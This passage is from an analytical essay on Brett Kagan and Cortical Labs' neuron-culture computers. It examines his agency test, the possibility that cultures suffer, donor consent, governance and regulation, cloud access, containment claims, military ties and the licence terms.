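Kagan conflated these possibilities in May 2026. He mentioned metrics that turn out to be unrelated to consciousness and gave criticality as an example, but called it "necessary but not at all sufficient". In the study, that phrase described criticality's relation to learning. Discrediting one marker is useful because it removes one reason to suspect that the cells feel something, but it does not give us a reason to think they feel nothing.

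### Agency and the thermostat

His other technical argument is about agency, a system's capacity to control how it responds. He said in the podcast that it began as an argument with a friend who thought everything has some agency. Kagan wanted a formal reason why a thermostat has none.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems by what they do to the information they receive. They write I for the input, R for the response and ε for random noise:

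- In Class I, R = αI + ε. The system passes the input on, perhaps stronger or weaker, and keeps no memory of it. A simple reflex is an example.
- In Class II, R = T[I] + ε. The system transforms the input in a way that nobody could simply reverse, and may remember past inputs, but the rule T stays fixed.
- In Class III, the rule itself changes. After each response, Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ), so what the system did last time alters how it treats the next input.

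They propose that only Class III systems can be agents. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. Its rule stays the same however many cold nights it goes through, so it is not in Class III and cannot be an agent.

It is less clear which class the thermostat does belong to. In Class I, anyone who knows the system should be able to work out the input from the output, apart from noise. But the thermostat keeps the heating on at both 15 and 18 degrees, so its output does not reveal the temperature. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although "bang-bang" is the engineering term for any controller that switches between fully on and fully off. In their simulation of a thermostat, a regular timer does the switching, whatever the input. These problems do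 not affect the conclusion that a thermostat lacks agency, because neither class qualifies.

The boundary between Class II and Class III is more important and harder to draw. The team illustrates it with memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on past voltages. They put an ordinary memristor in Class II because it has memory but follows fixed equations. They simulate one that also adjusts its own sensitivity and baseline in response to its recent activity, and put it in Class III.

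But the adjustments also follow fixed equations. An engineer could treat sensitivity and baseline as two more things the component remembers, and the whole device would then have a fixed rule, as in Class II. The classification therefore depends partly on how someone describes the system. The team can show that the adaptive device's response drifts over time while the ordinary one's settles, but they say they do not try to measure adaptivity precisely.

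Class III is also easy to qualify for. The team includes the adaptive memristor, which does not learn and which nobody would call an agent, as well as recurrent neural networks (a common kind of AI program) and standard models of biological neurons. Neuron cultures would presumably qualify too, in which case the test cannot show whether they are agents.

If cultures belong in Class III, blindsight is also a poor model for what they do. The team suggests that blindsight may be a Class II process, with fixed transformations in older parts of the visual system.

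Kagan usually describes the limits of the test correctly. He told the podcast's host that it can exclude agency but cannot prove it, and that agency would also require things like intention. But when they discussed single cells, he first guessed that a cell probably has no agency, then allowed that it might. He said a test would give "yes or no", although by his own account it can only rule agency out or fail to rule it out.

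He also suggested extending the method to consciousness by finding something a system must have to be conscious and ruling out systems that lack it. The agency test cannot be used this way until someone shows that sentience, the capacity to feel, requires agency. Agency is about control, and it is not obvious that a creature must be able to change how it responds in order to feel pain.

### The case for caution

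Some ethicists outside the company take the possibility of suffering more seriously. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) argues that if we accept the neuroscientific assumptions of DishBrain's creators, its design may risk causing artificial suffering, and recommends caution.

One way to fill in the argument is to assume, following the free energy principle, that living systems are driven to avoid surprise, and to add that suffering is how it feels to fail at this. The random stimulation after every miss could then plausibly cause suffering. The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, and the Pong experiment provides no evidence for it. The cells changed their activity when the feedback was unpredictable, but that could happen without any feeling, just as the adaptive memristor adjusts without any.

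The argument is still a problem for Kagan because his team borrowed the word "sentience" from the same theory. He has since become more cautious about that theory, which weakens the first assumption, but the company still trains its cultures with random pulses after mistakes.

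## What he says about responsible development

On StarTalk, Kagan named three ethical issues that need attention: the donors who supply the cells, the uses of the technology, and the chance that a culture becomes conscious. He thought earlier work on stem cells and genetics had largely solved the problems with donors, and that people should judge each use individually.

Kagan gives his full position in a 2023 paper, *The Technology, Opportunities and Challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, written with five co-authors who work mainly on ethics, including the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu. The paper sets out the technology's likely benefits and proposes a way to handle its risks. Kagan told New Atlas that the bioethicists he worked with had "no vested interest", but he has one himself through his shares in Cortical Labs and his patents, which the paper declares.

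### The benefits he expects

Kagan's leading example is drug testing. He told New Atlas that only 1–2% of new drugs for neurological diseases succeed in clinical trials, and he partly blames the tests done beforehand. Researchers usually look at how a drug affects idle neurons, but he argues that neurons exist to process information. His team found that drugs could have very different effects when the cells were playing a game. On StarTalk he said that cultures mimicking epilepsy did not learn Pong, and that treatments that calmed their activity could improve their play.

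These results suggest that having cells play a game can reveal effects that don't appear when the cells are idle. The results don't yet show that a drug that helps a culture will help a patient, and Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to check this. One way would be to test drugs whose trial results are already known and see whether the cultures respond differently to the ones that worked and the ones that failed.

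He expects the same tests to spare animals. The 2023 paper appeals to the "subsidiarity principle", under which researchers should use whatever has the lowest moral status and can still do the job. That favours cultures over mice or monkeys when both can answer the question. Often cultures can't, because they have no liver to break down a drug and no behaviour beyond their electrical activity. Kagan and his co-authors claim only that cultures may reduce animal testing "in certain cases". Cortical Labs' product page, *Introducing the CL1*, advertises "an ethically superior alternative to animal testing" without that qualification.

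Treatment matched to the patient is further off. Most stem cell lines today come from people of European ancestry, and responses to a drug can vary with ancestry. Kagan and his co-authors suggest using several lines for now and later growing cultures from each patient's own cells. Human cultures mature slowly, so a patient might wait months for an answer. They also suggest that companies will lower prices to attract more customers, which is plausible but depends on competition.

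Kagan counts lower power use as an environmental benefit. The paper compares the brain with K, a Japanese supercomputer that draws 9.9 million watts, but the savings from an actual CL1 are far smaller. He also sees a scientific benefit, because cultures are simple enough for researchers to isolate what produces consciousness, and he thinks the answer could change how people treat animals. So far this work has only cast doubt on proposed markers of consciousness. To confirm one, researchers would probably need both conscious and non-conscious cultures, and he considers conscious cultures very unlikely.

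### Consent from donors

Cortical Labs makes its neurons from donated blood, according to Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*. *Tech firms are making computer chips with human cells* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Sawai, 2022) asks whether donors know that their cells could end up in a computer, and whether their consent is valid if they don't. It cites the case of Henrietta Lacks, an African-American woman whose cells researchers and companies used without her knowledge, and whose family had received no compensation as of 2022.

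Kagan said that fully informed consent was "of paramount importance" and that any donor should be able to negotiate compensation. The 2023 paper repeats these conditions but does not describe the company's agreements with donors.

In later work, Kagan treats more of this as open than he did on StarTalk. In *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026) discuss organoids, which are balls of tissue grown from stem cells. They ask whether donors should consent broadly to many kinds of research or separately to each purpose, and whether donors can withdraw cells that a laboratory has already turned into a cell line. A company that sells devices could have to track down cultures in other people's laboratories to honour a withdrawal.

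### Anticipatory governance

Kagan calls his general approach anticipatory governance. He explained it to New Atlas as identifying a technology's likely benefits and problems early, then trying to increase the benefits and reduce the problems. For a company like his, the 2023 paper implies several jobs:

- Agree with the rest of the field on what terms like "sentience" mean.
- Look for measurements that would show when a culture has acquired something morally important.
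- Ask the public and others with a stake in the technology where the ethical limits should lie.
- Change its practice as new evidence comes in.

Kagan and colleagues lean toward the view that intelligence matters less morally than the capacity for a wide range of good and bad experiences. On that view, a cell culture would not deserve protection just because it played chess brilliantly.

Cortical Labs has begun some of this work. Its home page links to a letter and a survey on terminology, and the agency test is an attempt at a useful measurement. But the paper names no result that would make the company stop and no outsider who could force it to, so a company could carry out every step without ever changing its plans.

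Kagan also told New Atlas that he knew of few fields, "or perhaps any", that had built ethics into their foundations in this way. The Human Genome Project is a precedent, since from 1990 it set aside part of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social issues.

### Regulation and conscious cultures

Kagan does not want people to think that "science is running amok", but he told New Atlas that nobody yet understood the technology well enough to regulate it. The 2023 paper adds that researchers may learn what to measure only by developing the technology further, and warns against "obstructive precautionary measures".

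This is a good objection to a rule that depends on detecting consciousness, but many useful rules do not. A government could require donor consent, independent review or limits on military use without knowing whether a culture feels anything. Hyun, Scharf-Deering and Lunshof (2020), in *Ethical Issues Related to Brain Organoid Research*, argue that regulators and researchers can adapt what they have learned from stem cell policy. Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, agree that existing guidelines do not cover the moral status of organoids, but they propose a framework that would.

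In 1975, biologists set a precedent for making rules early when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering while its risks were still uncertain. Prabhune reports in *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* that neuroscientists and bioethicists have since met there to discuss guidelines for neural organoids.

Learning by building more complex systems also carries a risk. In *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, McKeown (2023) describes a dilemma in which researchers who look for the line between conscious and unconscious organoids may create some that suffer, but if they don't look, they may create them without knowing.

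Kagan is "very against" slippery-slope arguments and wants a tiered response instead. The field would first agree on its terms, then find markers of consciousness, and only then decide how to treat a culture that had them. He is right that a culture playing Pong badly does not put us on a path to suffering brains in jars. However, his tiers are a sequence of research tasks and do not set levels of protection. In *Pigs with human brain cells and biological chips*, Koplin (2023) ties protection to what an entity cares about. He argues that if an entity came to value its life as much as a typical human does, we should be just as hesitant to kill it. Kagan could adopt a scale like this now, before he can measure where a culture falls on it.

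He also told New Atlas that experiments on a partly conscious culture might still be justified. He argued that people already experiment on conscious animals, and that work on the culture might lead to a cure for dementia. He stressed that this was speculative.

The comparison with animals is fair, but the rules of animal research should then apply too. Scientists who use animals generally need a committee's approval, and they have to limit pain and consider alternatives. Kagan's subsidiarity principle would also require researchers to use an unconscious culture wherever one would do. Animals can show distress, but an organoid can't, as Discover's *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma* points out, so limiting any pain it feels would be especially hard.

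The dementia example also justifies only research with a comparable benefit, so it would not justify making a culture mine Bitcoin if the culture were conscious. In the same interview, Kagan said people had asked whether the cells could mine Bitcoin or play music. He wanted to make the technology available even for ideas that seemed "a bit out there", though the company supports some more than others.

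### The critics who became co-authors

Kagan told New Atlas that some of his co-authors had started out as opponents. He said they wrote a paper "basically calling for prohibition" and agreed with him after he pointed out errors in it. They then published a piece in The Conversation and joined him on the 2023 paper. He described "a great sort of 180" in much of the community.

The paper he meant is almost certainly *Mapping the Ethical Issues of Brain Organoid Research and Application* (Sawai, Hayashi and colleagues, 2021). Kagan, Duc and colleagues replied to it in *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* (2022) and objected to its talk of what should be "permissible and impermissible", a phrase close to the one he quoted to New Atlas.

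One dispute was over the perturbational complexity index, which researchers use on unresponsive patients. They stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of its response. Sawai and colleagues had proposed using the index on organoids. Kagan and colleagues replied that disturbing an ant nest can also produce a complex response, but this does not mean the nest is conscious. The example shows that a high score does not prove consciousness in every system, though the index might still be informative about human neurons.

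They also disputed the call for precaution, arguing that limits on organoids could prolong experiments on more complex animals. This argument is strong for medical research but much weaker for computing, where a culture usually replaces a chip rather than an animal.

Kagan's story is partly right. His critics did become collaborators, though only one of the nine, Tsutomu Sawai, also signed the 2023 paper. In his own reply to them, Kagan described the critics as proposing regulation and precaution, and did not accuse them of wanting a ban. Sawai wrote the Conversation article with Savulescu and Christopher Gyngell, and it still raised the concern that a system like DishBrain might come to experience unpredictable stimulation as pain.

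The collaboration has grown since then. Four of the nine critics co-wrote the 2026 consensus paper with Kagan, its second author. Andrea Lavazza also co-wrote it. He and Alice Andrea Chinaia had argued, in a commentary printed after Kagan and colleagues' reply, that machines joined to conscious organoids would inherit the organoids' moral status. Kagan's position has changed too. Ishida and colleagues call for rigorous oversight and "adaptive regulatory frameworks", which is hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement that nobody could regulate the field yet.

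### From a box to a data centre

In 2023 Kagan told New Atlas that making the technology affordable was an ethical benefit. Cortical Labs had some prototype boxes and was planning a cloud service, which he compared to Amazon's, "but for biology". Capital Brief's *Cortical Labs' push to commercialise biological computing* reports that the company showed 30 CL1s at a trade fair in Spain in March 2025 and began selling devices and remote access.

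The FPS Review's *The CL1 Is a $35,000 Computer* gives the price in its title. RoboHorizon's *Cortical Labs Is Now Renting Out Human Brain Cells in the Cloud* (2026) reports that access to one unit costs about $2,170 a month, so sixteen months of rent would roughly equal the purchase price. That is probably cheap for a research group that would otherwise need to build a laboratory, but expensive for a student paying alone.

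Students have also gained access through the company's cloud, which opened to early users in late 2025. Early access included a hackathon that Information Age says Stanford University ran, and that event led to the Doom demonstration. In February 2026, museum visitors in Melbourne heard a CL1 make music through a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer. For an earlier work, the artist Jenn Leung turned an audience's movements into stimulation for the cells.

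In March 2026, Cortical Labs launched a Melbourne data centre with 120 CL1s. Kagan said a government grant helped commercialise the cloud service behind it, according to DataCentreNews UK. NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school that hosts the Singapore project, showed guests a prototype on 6 August. It has 20 units, according to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, and is still far from the planned size.

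Kagan has done much of what he promised on access, though wider access still depends on one company. In a March 2026 discussion with colleagues, Widdicombe asked how to keep such systems open when online platforms increasingly lock users in. Kagan explained how the cloud lowers the barriers to entry, but did not say what would keep them low.

### Whether the cells are easier to contain

Kagan argues that a biological system is safer than software because it cannot copy itself over the internet. On StarTalk he said that a small cup of bleach could destroy even a superintelligence in a dish. It would be a single brain with only the capabilities its makers gave it.

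He is right about copying, because a culture stores what it has learned in the connections among its cells, and nobody knows how to send those through a cable. But a system can do harm without moving if it controls equipment elsewhere. The hybrid computers he proposes would also contain software that anyone could copy as easily as any other.

The cloud weakens his other assurances. Cortical Labs invites customers to connect cameras and actuators, the parts that make machines move, so users now decide many of the system's capabilities. Leung told the museum that she wanted to explore communication between cell cultures, which would make "just one brain" less accurate. None of this is dangerous while the cells struggle to choose among three moves, and for now the people writing the code are a greater risk. The cloud has one safety advantage, which is that the company can cut off a remote user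 more easily than it can recover a device it has sold.

Killing a culture with bleach also solves only the safety problem. If the culture had enough moral status, killing it could be a serious wrong, even though bleach is the easiest way to contain it.

### Military money and conditions of use

In 2023, New Atlas asked Kagan about military funding. He confirmed that Cortical Labs was collaborating with Monash University and the University of Melbourne, and referred the interviewer to Monash's press release. He added that the company had developed DishBrain mostly in-house.

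Monash had announced the grant, worth almost A$600,000, that July. It came from Australia's National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grants program. Adeel Razi, a Monash neuroscientist and co-author of the Pong paper, led the project, which aimed to develop machines that can keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. "Military funding" is therefore a loose description, and the grant is not evidence that anyone was building a weapon.

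The security connection goes beyond this grant. Capital Brief's *The startup that taught brain cells to play Pong* (2026) lists In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, among the company's backers. Hon Weng Chong, the company's founder, told Information Age that he saw opportunities in drones and robots. Ishida and colleagues warn that connecting organoids to machinery could lead to military uses. Kagan's brief answer was a missed opportunity, because anticipatory governance should include discussing such uses in public.

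Cortical Labs' *End User License Agreement* for the CL1 allows only research and education, and forbids "unlawful or unethical purposes", including autonomous weapons. Users must follow applicable laws and ethical standards, and may not use the device for diagnosis or treatment without authorisation. The company can end the licence if they break its terms. The agreement covers anyone "accessing" the system, which plausibly includes cloud users.

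Cortical Labs does not require approval from an ethics committee. Gadget Review's *Cortical Labs Unveils CL1* reported that the company emphasised bioethics oversight and that the approvals needed would depend on the location and use. That leaves much to local law, and a hobbyist working from home may have no committee to ask. In Live Science's report on the 2025 launch, *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*, Kagan discussed better drug testing, while Silvia Velasco, a stem cell researcher, called the worry about suffering "unfounded" for now.

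The licence doesn't define "unethical" or specify who decides. It lets the company collect usage data only in anonymised form, which would make it harder to identify a customer who broke the rules. Cortical Labs could fix part of this by asking cloud users to describe their projects before they get access, and sending doubtful projects to an independent committee.
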